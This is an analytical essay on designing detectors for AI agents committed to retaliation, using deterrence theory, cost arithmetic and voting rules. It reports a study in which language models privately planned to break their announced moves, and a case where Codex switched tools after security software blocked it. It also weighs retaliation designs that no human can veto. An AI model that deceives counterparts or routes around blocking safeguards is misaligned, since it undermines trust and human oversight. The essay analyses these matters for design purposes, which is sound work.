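# Designing AI retaliation detectors to limit the damage of misfires

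## Committed AI agents, their triggers and the cost of a misfire

Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening to punish it. Scholars of war, law and bargaining have studied it for decades, mostly assuming that the people involved can change their minds at the last moment. AI agents are software systems that pursue goals and act with little human direction. A designer can, however, build an agent that retaliates whenever a detector reports an attack, even if retaliation no longer serves the agent or its owner by then. This is a committed agent, and the detector output that sets off the retaliation is its trigger.

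Rivals have little reason to think an AI agent is bluffing if it cannot hold back from retaliating. But detectors make mistakes, so such an agent will sometimes misfire, punishing a party that did not attack. A misfire can follow a false alarm, when the detector reports an attack that never happened, or a misidentification, when the agent punishes the wrong party for a real attack. The design problem is how to make misfires rarer or less harmful without persuading rivals that they would now gain from attacking.

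### Why an agent would bind itself

Carrying out a serious threat tends to hurt the one who made it. Suppose one firm's agent threatens to cut off all business with a second firm if that firm steals its data. After a theft, cutting off business would hurt both firms and bring no data back. A thief who foresees this will doubt the threat. Schelling (1960) observed in *The Strategy of Conflict* that people who make such threats have no incentive to carry them out, before the event or after it. They do have an incentive to bind themselves to carry them out, because all the benefit comes from making the threat.

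Binding oneself means giving up a choice where the other side can see it. In one of Schelling's examples, a driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, so the other driver, if he notices, must yield to avoid a crash. In another, someone carrying explosives that any scuffle would set off may deter an assault better than someone who keeps control of them. In both cases, the opponent has the last chance to avoid the damage. Decades later, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling quoted his earlier book: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself".

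People and states find it hard to make binding commitments. Schelling remarked that they have no simple, universal way to do so, and that most of the available ways are ambiguous or unsure. Software might make it easier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact, defines a commitment as binding oneself to a course of action so that backing out is impossible or costly. It calls a commitment credible when others believe that the actor will follow through. The survey lists AI agents among the possible devices for making commitments, since an agent can act on complicated conditions on its owner's behalf.

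An AI agent's announcement alone would not be enough to make its threat credible. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, put three frontier language models through six repeated games in which each model planned in private, announced its move to the others, and then acted. When models broke their announcements, the private plan usually already contained the breach, in over 90% of cases where deception was highest. The same model could keep all its announcements in one game and break nearly all of them in another. Some models treated announcements as binding, while others treated them as cheap talk. A rival that knows of such results will want to see that the agent's designers built it to carry out the threat.

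Once an agent is firmly bound to retaliate, the main risk shifts from a bluff that leaves an attack unpunished to retaliation over a false alarm. With a perfect detector, the commitment would do very little harm because, as Schelling reasoned, the more certain the punishment, the less likely that anyone ever has to inflict it. That reasoning fails with a fallible detector, because the agent will retaliate on false alarms even if every rival is behaving, and nobody checks whether the alarm makes sense before the agent acts.

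*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives two precedents. The Soviet Union developed Perimeter, an automated system better known as Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. If it had been activated by mistake, there would have been little chance to call off the launch. In Iraq in 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. That system was built for defence, not retaliation, but it is a useful case because it was not fully binding. Its operators had one minute to override it and decided to trust it.

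### How a learned trigger goes wrong

A trigger can be as simple as a seal that breaks. Attacks through computer networks or markets rarely break a seal, so a designer is more likely to detect them with a learned trigger, a statistical model fitted to past examples of attacks and ordinary activity. The model scores each new situation, and the agent retaliates if the score passes a threshold.

Some attacks look like ordinary activity and some ordinary activity looks like an attack, so no detection threshold separates the two perfectly. Raising the threshold spares more innocent parties but lets more attackers through. Schelling described the same tradeoff in military warning systems, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. Money and ingenuity can reduce both errors, but with a given budget, stricter criteria against one generally mean looser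 criteria against the other.

Attacks are also rare, at least where deterrence is working, so a model may have few real examples to learn from. Even a well-made model will spend nearly all its time processing innocent behaviour, where the only mistake it can make is a false alarm.

Machine-learning systems can do badly in situations unlike those in their training data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* names the behaviour of other agents as a key source of such situations, because those agents and their designers keep adapting. It gives the example of a negotiating agent that can be catastrophically overconfident when the stakes are high because its training partners used too narrow a range of tactics.

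Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) reports that AI coding agents, which write programs and install the software they need, were setting off rules the security vendor had written to catch human attackers. The analysis covers seven days of data in June 2026 from customers' Windows machines, which Sophos' software monitors for intruders. Among the rules that block an action outright, those against stealing credentials accounted for 56.2% of the hits traced to AI agents, and those against running suspicious programs for another 28.8%, counted by the number of machines affected.

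The individual cases are more informative than the percentages. In one, a browser-automation add-on used with the coding agent Claude Code decrypted stored browser data, almost certainly for a harmless purpose, by a method that a thief would also use. In another, OpenAI's Codex tried to download Python from its official site with a Windows tool that intruders favour. After the software blocked several attempts, Codex switched to a second tool that intruders also favour. Sophos notes that this kind of switching used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script. The Hacker News (2026) similarly observed that defenders had long treated the whole set of behaviours as strong signals of an attack, but that AI agents were now producing them.

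These were detection rules, not a learned classifier, but a classifier trained on data from before coding agents became common would have had the same problem. Sophos calls its data a first, short look and says that the shift is "not large yet", and the data don't include a false-alarm rate. The company also thinks that some of the rules should keep firing, because decrypting someone's passwords is risky whoever does it. That policy is sensible for a rule that stops a download, but it would be a poor one for a trigger that starts a punishment, which should depend on whether anybody attacked.

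### The deterrence margin

Whether the threat works on a rival that weighs its options depends on four quantities:

- the detection rate, d: the share of real attacks that set off the trigger;
- the false-alarm rate, f: the share of quiet periods, those without an attack, in which the trigger goes off anyway;
- the penalty, P: what retaliation costs the party it hits;
- the gain, g: what the rival gets from attacking.

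In any period the rival can attack or stay quiet. If it attacks, it gains g and expects to lose d × P. If it stays quiet, it gains nothing and still expects to lose f × P, because the agent may retaliate on a false alarm. Staying quiet is the better choice when −fP is greater than g − dP. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

(d − f) × P > g

The left-hand side is the deterrence margin, the extra penalty a rival expects if it attacks. False alarms reduce this margin because a rival that may be punished even if it doesn't attack has less reason to hold back. Some scholars of law and economics dispute that mistaken punishment weakens deterrence.

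In an invented example, a rival gains 20 by attacking, the penalty is 100, and the detector catches 90% of attacks but raises a false alarm in 2% of quiet periods.

| The rival's choice | Expected result | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | g − dP | 20 − 90 = −70 |
| Stay quiet | −fP | −2 |

The margin is (0.90 − 0.02) × 100 = 88, far above the gain of 20, and the rival stays quiet.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) has a more general form of the same condition, in a game-theoretic model whose main application is cyberwarfare. The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to strike, and only that attacker knows how much a strike would be worth. The defender then sees a signal, which may be a "null" signal that means business as usual, and decides whom to retaliate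 against, if anyone. The defender gets some benefit from retaliating against the guilty party but takes a net loss from retaliating against an innocent one.

Three kinds of error can occur, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each. The first is a false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, but it was a test by hackers working for the party's own Michigan branch. The second is a detection failure, as when Iran blamed faulty parts, poor engineering or domestic sabotage for damage that the Stuxnet computer worm was doing to its centrifuges. The third is a misidentification. In 1998 the US Department of Defense at first attributed an intrusion into its networks to Iraq, when the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The US went as far as sending a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks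 seemed to come from.

Their Lemma 1 gives the gain above which attacker i will strike:

x*ᵢ = Σₛ [πᵢ(s) − π₀(s)] × rᵢ(s)

Here πᵢ(s) is the probability of signal s if i attacks, π₀(s) is its probability if nobody attacks, and rᵢ(s) is the probability that the defender retaliates against i after that signal. The sum runs over all signals. The proof compares the two options set out above. Attacking brings i the gain but changes its chance of facing retaliation from the π₀ sum to the πᵢ sum. With a single rival, one kind of alarm and certain retaliation, the right-hand side simplifies to d − f. The model sets the penalty at 1, so gains are expressed as fractions of the penalty. In the illustration, the cutoff is 0.88 and the rival's gain is 0.20.

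The general form also accounts for misidentification. If the agent punishes somebody else for i's attack, i escapes punishment for it, so the effective detection rate falls. Punishment for other parties' attacks harms i but does not enter the general form, because i cannot avoid it by not attacking and so it does not affect i's choice.

In the basic model, the defender makes no commitment and decides whether to retaliate after seeing the signal. The lemma also applies to a committed agent, because attackers respond only to the probabilities of retaliation, whether the defender chose them on the spot or fixed them beforehand. Baliga and colleagues use the same cutoff when they study a defender who can commit.

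### Why most triggers can be false

A detector with a margin of 88 can still do a lot of harm through misfires. Over 1,000 quiet periods, a false-alarm rate of 2% produces 20 misfires, and an innocent rival loses 2,000 in all, a hundred times what it could have gained from one attack.

The share of triggers that are real depends on how often attacks happen, which does not appear in the margin. If a fraction q of periods contains an attack, the share is dq ÷ [dq + f(1 − q)]. If one period in 1,000 contains an attack in the illustration, the detector raises on average 0.9 correct alarms and about 20 false ones over 1,000 periods, so only about 4% of triggers are real. With the same detector, the share rises to 31% if one period in 100 contains an attack, and to 83% if one in 10 does. For half of the triggers to be real when attacks come once in 1,000 periods, the false-alarm rate would have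 to fall from 2% to about 0.09%.

This is a particular problem for deterrence because success lowers q. As Baliga and colleagues point out, the more attacks a defender deters by retaliating aggressively, the larger the share of perceived attacks that are false alarms. If a threat deterred every attacker, any retaliation would punish the innocent. Wolitzky said in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that a defender that blindly commits to retaliating more after every apparent attack runs a greater risk of retaliating after false alarms.

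In the model, an uncommitted defender retaliates only if the benefit of hitting a guilty party, as a fraction of the loss from hitting an innocent one, exceeds the probability that the target is innocent. If only 4% of triggers are real, the benefit would have to be about 96% of that loss, and many defenders would not retaliate. Rivals who foresaw this would attack more, and attacks would no longer be rare. A committed agent keeps attacks rare by acting on alarms that a sensible defender judging each case separately would dismiss. The same commitment causes its misfires, so a designer cannot simply remove them by giving the agent better judgment at the last moment.

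### Damage beyond the penalty

The penalty P measures only the harm to the target, which is the only part of the damage that the rival considers. The total damage from a misfire can be much larger, because it also includes harm to bystanders, losses to the agent's own side from carrying out the threat, and whatever the target does in return. An innocent target has a strong motive to retaliate, since it sees the misfire as an unprovoked attack.

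*The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, an article for general readers by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, warns that hitting back hard after every cyberattack risks striking the wrong party and can escalate into a potentially catastrophic conflict. Their formal model leaves out this escalation because its attackers never face attack themselves, but they sketch a possible extension. B attacks A, and A blames C and strikes it. C then correctly identifies A and strikes back, and the fighting spreads. If C cannot tell who struck it, it may do nothing, so poor attribution can keep the conflict from spreading. How far a misfire spreads therefore depends partly on how well the victim can identify the agent. A committed agent will be easy to identify if it advertises its threat, as it must for the threat to deter.

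A misfire is worse if the target is also a committed agent, because the target's own trigger may correctly register the misfire as an attack. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that commitments set off by a few agents could cascade through a network, and that fast-moving agents leave people little time to react. Its best-known example of a fast feedback loop is the 2010 "flash crash", when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Later research concluded that high-speed trading programs did not cause the crash but contributed to it.

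Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that half of the 20 misfires each provoke a counterstrike that does 100 in damage to the agent's side. The total damage rises from 2,000 to 3,000, but the margin is still 88, so a designer who looked only at the margin would miss the increase. Conversely, a change that leaves P alone could limit bystander harm or counter-retaliation without weakening deterrence.

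### Three ways to lose credibility

Other safeguards do reduce credibility, which here means how firmly a rival believes that the penalty for an attack will be large and likely enough to make attacking not worthwhile. A safeguard can weaken that belief if it leads the agent to punish fewer attacks or impose smaller penalties, or if it makes the agent's rule harder for rivals to verify.

An agent that retaliates less readily will usually leave some real attackers unpunished. In the illustration, each percentage point of detection lost lowers the margin by 1, and each percentage point of false alarms removed raises it by 1. Because the false alarm rate is only 2%, a safeguard that lowers detection by more than two points weakens deterrence on balance, even if it eliminates false alarms. The threat would still deter a rival with a gain of 20 as long as detection stayed above 22%, with false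 alarms still at 2%.

Smaller penalties cut both the margin and the direct harm of each misfire in the same proportion. With the detector unchanged, a penalty of about 23 would still deter the rival in the illustration.

Both limits look generous because the example fixes the attacker's gain at 20. A real designer rarely knows the gain, and in the model of Baliga and colleagues it is each attacker's private information. A rival that stands to gain 80 stays quiet when the margin is 88 and attacks when it is 75. Whenever the margin falls, rivals whose gains lie between the new margin and the old one are no longer deterred, and the designer may not learn how many there are until they attack.

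Verification also matters, because a rival acts on what it believes about the agent and cannot see the true values of d, f and P. If the rival assigns probability b to the agent being bound, and thinks an unbound agent would never retaliate, the condition becomes b × (d − f) × P > g. In the illustration, b must exceed about 23%. For a rival with a gain of 80, it must exceed 91%, so even modest doubt would stop the threat from deterring that rival.

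Schelling advised leaving as little room as possible for judgment or discretion, since any loophole that the other side can see weakens the commitment. Many safeguards are such loopholes, because a rival cannot easily tell an exception meant to protect the innocent from an excuse to back down. Letting the rival read the agent's code could help in principle, but *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper on commitment between agents, notes that this is less reliable when nobody can inspect the code fully or when its owner can modify it afterward. A learned trigger is hard to inspect, and every further condition on retaliation is one more thing to check. A human veto also gives the rival reason to doubt the threat. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, some threats may be credible only to the extent that no human can intervene, which gives those who make them a reason to leave the decision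 to a machine.

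## The case for severe and automatic retaliation

A designer who wants to preserve a threat's full credibility can build an agent that imposes a heavy penalty immediately every time its trigger fires, and that nobody can call off. The best arguments for this design come from Thomas Schelling and Herman Kahn, two American strategists of the early nuclear age, although both had serious doubts about it. Its four features are certainty, severity, speed and simplicity. A designer can adopt some without the others, and the arguments for each differ.

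### Certainty

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagined the United States publishing a code of conduct for the Soviet bloc and threatening general war over any breach. If Soviet leaders believed the threat, the United States could set whatever rules it liked. The war would destroy the United States too, but that would be little comfort to the Soviets. Schelling thought it would not be crazy for a government to bind itself to carry out such a threat, provided the other side understood what would follow from breaking the rules and was in control of its own actions.

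The threat was hard to make believable, because the Soviets would expect the Americans to think again and offer one more chance. Schelling wrote that when deterrence fails, it is usually because someone thought he saw an option that the government had not removed. Chiang Kai-shek removed one by moving many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where they could hardly retreat under fire and so would have to fight. Khrushchev tried an easier method in 1959, telling the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks to hold Berlin, Soviet rockets would "fly automatically". Schelling did not want the United States to rely on displays of that kind. If an agent could not hold back, a claim like Khrushchev's that it would retaliate automatically would be true.

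An agent can be fully committed to a retaliation rule even if the rule doesn't punish every trigger. Suppose an agent retaliates on only a share c of its triggers, chosen at random. The margin becomes c × (d − f) × P, so in the illustration an agent that retaliates half the time has a margin of 44 instead of 88, and it misfires 10 times instead of 20. A rival that weighs expected losses would see no difference between this agent and one that always imposes a penalty of 50. Both agents are committed, since neither can choose to spare the rival. As Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict*, saying that one "may" retaliate normally weakens a threat because it amounts to admitting that one can still choose not to. If one really has no choice, the threat can work even though the punishment is uncertain.

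### Severity

A heavier penalty can make up for a detector that misses attacks. Rearranging the condition for deterrence gives the smallest penalty that works:

P > g ÷ (d − f)

The table applies this to the invented example. The rival's gain stays at 20 and the false-alarm rate at 2%, while the detector gets worse at catching attacks.

| Detection rate | Penalty must exceed | Harm to an innocent rival over 1,000 quiet periods, at that penalty |
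|---|---|---|
| 90% | 23 | 455 |
| 50% | 42 | 833 |
| 22% | 100 | 2,000 |
| 12% | 200 | 4,000 |
| 4% | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 2% | no penalty is enough | – |

An agent that misses 88% of attacks can therefore deter this rival as well as one that misses 10%, provided it retaliates about nine times as hard. Schelling went further and wrote that no threat is "too large" to deter unless its size makes it hard to believe. He contrasted threats with promises, which have to be kept when they work, so promising more than necessary is wasteful. A threat has to be carried out only when it fails, so making a successful threat larger than necessary wastes nothing.

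False alarms undo that last step, because the agent then carries out the threat even when it has succeeded. The right-hand column shows that as detection gets worse, the designer has to hurt the innocent more to keep the rival deterred. A designer whose own side bears none of that harm may not count it. The bottom row shows that even the most severe penalty cannot deter the rival if the alarm is as likely in a quiet period as during an attack, because the penalty multiplies the difference between d and f, which is then zero.

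Schelling's remark about size covered only the power to deter. Later in the same book he took up the risk that a threat goes off by accident, with the example of a watchdog whose readiness to bite trespassers also makes it bite passers-by. Let t be the probability that the threatener carries out the threat if the rival defies it, and suppose that the probability of an accident is proportional to it, at a × t. If the threatener gains 1 when the rival complies and loses Y when the threat goes off by accident, a threat strong enough to deter is worth

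1 − at(1 + Y)

This falls as t rises, so Schelling concluded that the best threat barely exceeds the minimum needed to deter. If a or Y is large enough, no threat is worth making.

### Speed

Schelling pointed out that after a threat fails, there is usually a stage before the punishment when both sides want to undo the commitment, since punishment can no longer prevent the attack. A rival who expects a pause at this stage can plan to use it to bargain or to disable the agent, and retaliating immediately removes the pause.

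Schelling found everyday devices with the same purpose. Some police forces issued numbered tickets that nobody could erase, so an officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver could no longer give in to the driver's threats. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver did not control the alarm and lock.

These examples support removing the power to cancel retaliation more than they support retaliating quickly. The deterrence margin does not include time, and a delay weakens the threat only if the rival can use it to escape the penalty or expects somebody to relent. Fast retaliation also leaves people little time to stop a mistake. An agent bound to retaliate after a fixed delay would keep most of its credibility against a rival that cannot use the delay to escape the penalty.

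### Simplicity

A rule with no exceptions gives rivals less to check and less to argue about afterwards. Schelling thought that a threat must be tied to visible acts, even if that makes it somewhat arbitrary. It may have to cover carrying weapons, whether or not anyone uses them, or suspicious behaviour when nobody has seen an offence. He gave the example of the US agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which announced in 1950 that it would adjust aid to reward countries with sound policies and penalise the others. The scheme was implausible because the agency had not fixed the base amounts, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had adjusted anything.

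President Kennedy announced a much simpler rule in his address of 22 October 1962, at the start of the Cuban missile crisis. The United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against any nation in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack requiring full retaliation. Under this rule, the United States would not need to find out who had ordered the launch. Schelling considered the threatened response disproportionate and probably inconsistent with Kennedy's own military policy, but not entirely incredible.

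*Empty Commitments* (2026), a paper on agents that promise what they cannot deliver, uses a definition of commitment between software agents that has six parts: who owes the action, to whom, what the action is, the condition that calls for it, the time allowed, and what would release the debtor. An agent that answers any alarm with the full penalty, immediately and with no possibility of release, leaves a rival little to verify. More complex commitments are harder to disclose. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) warns that conditional commitments, in which one agent's commitment depends on the others', require agents to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical.

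A simple rule can still have a complicated trigger. A rival cannot tell from the rule "retaliate whenever the classifier's score exceeds 0.9" which actions will produce such a score. A crude, visible test is easier to understand but will usually catch more innocent behaviour, as Sophos' rules did when harmless coding agents set them off.

The exchange can still favour deterrence. Suppose that, in the illustration, a rival is 70% confident that an agent with a complicated trigger is bound to retaliate, and expects no retaliation from an unbound agent. Switching to a crude test makes the rival fully confident but raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 10%. The margin as the rival sees it rises from about 62 to 80, but misfires rise from 20 to 100.

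### Kahn's doomsday machine

Kahn, who worked at the RAND Corporation, combined all four features in one imaginary device. He described it in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), in a passage that *Air Force Magazine* reprinted in 2014 as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine*. The device, perhaps thousands of feet underground, would be controlled by a computer linked to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device and destroy all human life. Kahn wrote that, barring problems such as coding errors, this would seem to be the ideal deterrent against a direct attack.

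He then adapted the machine to deter lesser provocations. The United States would publish a criminal code listing everything the Soviets were not allowed to do, and a computer kept well informed about world affairs would blow up the world if it detected a violation. This second machine more closely resembles an AI agent with a learned trigger. The first machine's trigger, five nuclear explosions, is hard to mistake for anything else, but a computer comparing world events with a long list of offences would have many chances to make a mistake.

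Kahn rejected both versions. According to the Hudson Institute, he wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the qualities that make a threat work but fails badly on control. Kahn accepted that it maximised the chance of successful deterrence, but objected that a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". Reliable human control would not have satisfied him either, because he doubted that any government would spend billions to give a few individuals such power over the world.

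The objection about numbers does not apply to an AI agent with a modest penalty, but the objection to automatic action still does, as does Kahn's prediction that the Soviets would rush to build their own machine. Many people would find building a doomsday machine more provoking than anything short of an attack, and some would find it worse than an attack. Each side would hurry to publish its code first, and the codes would almost certainly be incompatible, because the first paragraph of each would probably forbid the other side to build a machine.

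Schelling studied a milder version of this race. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind a speaker absolutely, so whoever makes the first firm offer wins the bargain. If the parties negotiate by letter, each may sign before the other's letter arrives, leaving both bound to incompatible demands. Schelling expected awareness of this danger to discourage people from committing themselves. Designers of AI agents may instead feel pressure to commit early, since an agent that commits late has to accept the rules of those that committed before it.

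One way out of the race is for each agent to commit to cooperating if the other does too. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, such conditional commitments can stabilise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both lose if both do it. The agents need some way to inspect each other's commitments, but this can be risky. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work showing that agents able to simulate one another can cooperate if distrust is the only obstacle, but that simulation can also leave them worse off by making new threats possible. A rival that can predict exactly what an agent will do knows that the agent's threats are real, but it also knows which threats will work against that agent.

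### Aggressive and committed defenders in a formal model

The model of Baliga and colleagues, described earlier, gives some formal support to the case for harsh retaliation. In the model, a defender is more aggressive if it gains more from hitting a guilty party relative to what it loses by hitting an innocent one. When a defender becomes more aggressive, no attacker attacks more often in equilibrium, and attacks generally become rarer (Proposition 3).

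A more aggressive defender deters attackers directly because it acts on weaker suspicion, so an attack increases the risk of punishment by more. It also deters them indirectly. If one attacker becomes less active, the defender will be more inclined to blame the others for any attack it sees, so they hold back too.

Theorem 4 compares a defender that decides after each signal with one that commits to a policy in advance. No attacker is more likely to attack the committed defender than the uncommitted one, even though in this model an uncommitted defender would already want to punish anyone it knew to be guilty. The uncommitted defender considers only whether retaliating this time is worth the risk of hitting an innocent party. The committed defender also counts the attacks its policy will prevent, so it retaliates in some cases that it would otherwise let pass.

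The theorem concerns the best policy a defender could commit to, which is not always the harshest. In an example by Baliga and colleagues, a defender faces one attacker and has two kinds of alarm. The weak alarm sounds with probability one third whether or not there has been an attack. The strong alarm sounds with probability one half after an attack and one sixth otherwise. Without commitment, the defender retaliates half the time after either alarm, and the attacker strikes at every opportunity. Under the best commitment, the defender ignores the weak alarm, because attacking does not make it more likely and so retaliating after it deters nobody. The defender retaliates three quarters of the time after the strong alarm. Attacking then raises the probability of retaliation by (1/2 − 1/6) × 3/4 = 1/4, which is just enough to deter an attacker whose gain is a quarter of the penalty.

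An agent that responds to every alarm with full force would get this example wrong. Baliga and colleagues discuss a proposal that would lead to the same mistake, which is to hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory. A server's location is weak evidence of who is using it, and punishing on that basis mostly adds innocent victims. Both results also concern how readily a defender retaliates, with the penalty held fixed. The same model gives some further support for severe penalties, since access to a weaker weapon can undermine deterrence.

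### The surplus margin

Once the margin exceeds a rival's gain, a harsher penalty does not deter that rival any further. In the illustration, the margin is 88 and the gain is 20, which leaves a surplus margin of 68. Doubling the penalty to 200 would raise the margin to 176 and the harm from false alarms from 2,000 to 4,000, without changing the rival's choice. Cutting the penalty to 25 would leave a margin of 22, which is still enough, and reduce the harm to 500. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that competitive training could make AI systems vengeful. It says that willingness to punish helps sustain cooperation, but that vengefulness is a cruder way to do this than carefully calibrated punishment.

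A defender of severity can reply that the designer doesn't know who the next rival will be or what it stands to gain, so the penalty should be larger than seems necessary. A larger penalty also helps if the detector turns out to be worse than the designer thought. If new methods of attack cut the detection rate from 90% to 40%, a penalty of 100 still gives a margin of 38 and deters the rival. With a penalty of 25, the margin falls to 9.5 and the rival attacks. Since attackers adapt and a learned trigger may do badly on unfamiliar behaviour, this is a good reason not to set the penalty at the bare minimum.

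Deterrence is a poor reason to keep raising the penalty. Going from 100 to 200 affects only rivals whose gains lie between 88 and 176. Baliga and colleagues use calculus to reach the same view. They find that extra aggression toward an attacker is most valuable if that attacker's gain is likely to be near the threshold, and that its value depends little on the attacker's overall aggressiveness. In the illustration, the higher penalty adds 2,000 in harm to an innocent rival over 1,000 quiet periods. If each attack does 100 in damage and harm to both sides counts equally, the agent would have to prevent 20 attacks by rivals with gains between 88 and 176 to break even. Without requiring evidence that such rivals exist, a designer could use the same argument to justify any penalty.

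A reserve also doesn't help against rivals that no penalty will deter. Schelling noted that a threat of any size can fail if the threatener has misjudged what the other side wants, the message doesn't get through, or the other side has already committed itself. He contrasted burglars who steal for money with those who steal for fun, whom no available threat can deter. Against the second kind, a larger threat only makes the eventual punishment more damaging to whoever has to carry it out.

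Increasing the penalty can raise the margin more than improving the detector can. With the penalty at 100, a perfect detector would raise the margin from 88 to 100, whereas doubling the penalty would raise it to 176. But a perfect detector would also eliminate all 20 misfires, while doubling the penalty would make each of them twice as harmful.

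## The case for requiring several detectors to agree

Nobody can build a perfect detector, but a designer can combine several and have the agent retaliate only when enough of them report an attack. The penalty can stay as severe as before, and the agent is still committed to imposing it. Random false alarms should seldom coincide, while a real attack should set off most of the detectors. The benefit depends heavily on which detectors the designer combines, because separately built systems tend to make the same mistakes.

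### Voting rules and their error rates

A voting rule sets how many detectors must fire before the agent retaliates. An "any" rule requires only one, a majority rule requires more than half, and an "all" rule requires every detector.

Suppose two detectors each have the 90% detection rate and 2% false-alarm rate of the invented example, and their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. If either can set off retaliation, an attack goes unpunished only when both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. But the false-alarm rate rises to 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%, because either detector can misfire. If both must fire, the agent punishes 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of attacks but misfires in only 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of quiet periods.

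For n detectors of equal quality and a rule that requires at least m of them, the detection rate of the whole group is

D = Σ C(n, k) × dᵏ × (1 − d)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = m to k = n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k detectors out of n. Putting f in place of d gives the group's false-alarm rate, F. For two out of three, D is 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 + 0.9³ = 97.2%, and F is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.12%.

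| Rule | Attacks punished | Margin | Misfires over 1,000 quiet periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 90% | 88 | 20 |
| Either of two | 99% | 95 | 40 |
| Both of two | 81% | 81 | 0.4 |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 94 | 59 |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 97 | 1.2 |
| All three | 72.9% | 73 | 0.008 |

Requiring two detectors to both fire reduces the margin by 7 points and cuts the harm to an innocent rival from 2,000 to 40. The agent still deters a rival that would gain 80, but barely. Requiring two out of three improves on a single detector in both margin and harm, because each detector is right more often than wrong in both situations, so a majority vote corrects occasional mistakes of either kind. Requiring all three prevents about one more misfire per 1,000 quiet periods but reduces the margin by 24 points.

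Even when two out of three detectors must agree, most of the agent's retaliation can still hit someone innocent if attacks are rare. If one period in 1,000 contains an attack, the share of triggers that are real rises from 4% with one detector to 45% with two out of three. The agent would also retaliate far less often than with one detector.

### A coalition that votes on retaliation

*Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) applies this arithmetic to a coalition of states that jointly owns a deterrent and votes on whether to use it. No such coalition exists today. Each member votes to retaliate with probability p after an attack and with probability q when there was none. A vote depends on what the member knows and how willing it is to act, so a low p can mean poor intelligence or weak resolve. Votes can carry different weights, and the coalition retaliates if the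 total weight of the votes to retaliate reaches a threshold.

Aambø compared voting schemes using the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which engineers first used for radar. Each threshold gives one point on the curve, with the false-retaliation rate on the horizontal axis and the rate of justified retaliation on the vertical axis. A perfect scheme's curve reaches the top left corner, while random guessing stays on the diagonal. The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a scheme's quality over all its thresholds, and is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect scheme. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher vote total than a randomly chosen non-attack, counting ties as half.

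The coalition in the paper has four members, and Aambø tested seven ways of weighting their votes in 14 "information environments", each of which sets p and q for every member. In the easiest environment, every member has p = 0.85 and q = 0.05. In the hardest, p = 0.55 and q = 0.45, which is close to tossing a coin. Equal weights had the highest average AUC, 0.932. Giving somewhat more weight to members with better technology scored 0.931, giving one member a veto at most thresholds scored 0.902, and leaving the decision to a single member scored 0.719.

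Aambø chose the environments by hand, so the difference between 0.932 and 0.931 means very little. It arose because unequal weights did better when the heavier votes belonged to the better-informed members and worse when they didn't. A designer who is unsure which detector is best therefore has a fair case for counting them equally.

The paper's score for the single decider is too low. A single yes-or-no vote gives a ROC curve made of two straight lines, and the area under it is (1 + p − q) ÷ 2, where p is the detection rate and q is the false-alarm rate. With p = 0.85 and q = 0.05, the area is 0.90, but the paper reports 0.879 because its calculation omits the area to the left of q. Including that area raises the single decider's average to about 0.79. It still ranks last, but the paper's finding that it did worse than guessing in one environment no longer holds.

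Aambø chose the threshold using Youden's J, the justified retaliation rate minus the false retaliation rate, and found that two votes out of four usually did best. Aambø calls this the majority rule, although the paper's definition requires more than half the votes. On average across 13 environments, excluding the near-random one, the coalition retaliates after 92% of attacks and in 12% of cases without an attack.

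Aambø concluded from the 92% that an adversary will attack only if the benefit is about 11.5 times the cost of retaliation. The adversary in this model collects the benefit only if it escapes retaliation, so the ratio is 0.92 ÷ 0.08. This leaves out the 12% risk of retaliation faced by an adversary that doesn't attack. Including it lowers the ratio to (0.92 − 0.12) ÷ 0.08 = 10, so the threat remains strong. The 12% is a much bigger problem, because if the coalition voted in every quiet period, it would misfire 120 times in 1,000, six times as often as the single detector in the illustration.

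### Why Youden's J picks too low a threshold

J is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which equals the deterrence margin divided by the penalty. The threshold with the highest J therefore deters most. But once the margin exceeds anything a rival could gain, maximizing deterrence is the wrong aim, whether through the choice of threshold or through larger penalties. The easiest of Aambø's environments shows how much harm choosing the threshold this way can do.

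| Votes needed, out of four | Retaliation after an attack | False retaliation | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 18.5% | 0.81 |
| 2 | 98.8% | 1.4% | 0.97 |
| 3 | 89.0% | 0.05% | 0.89 |
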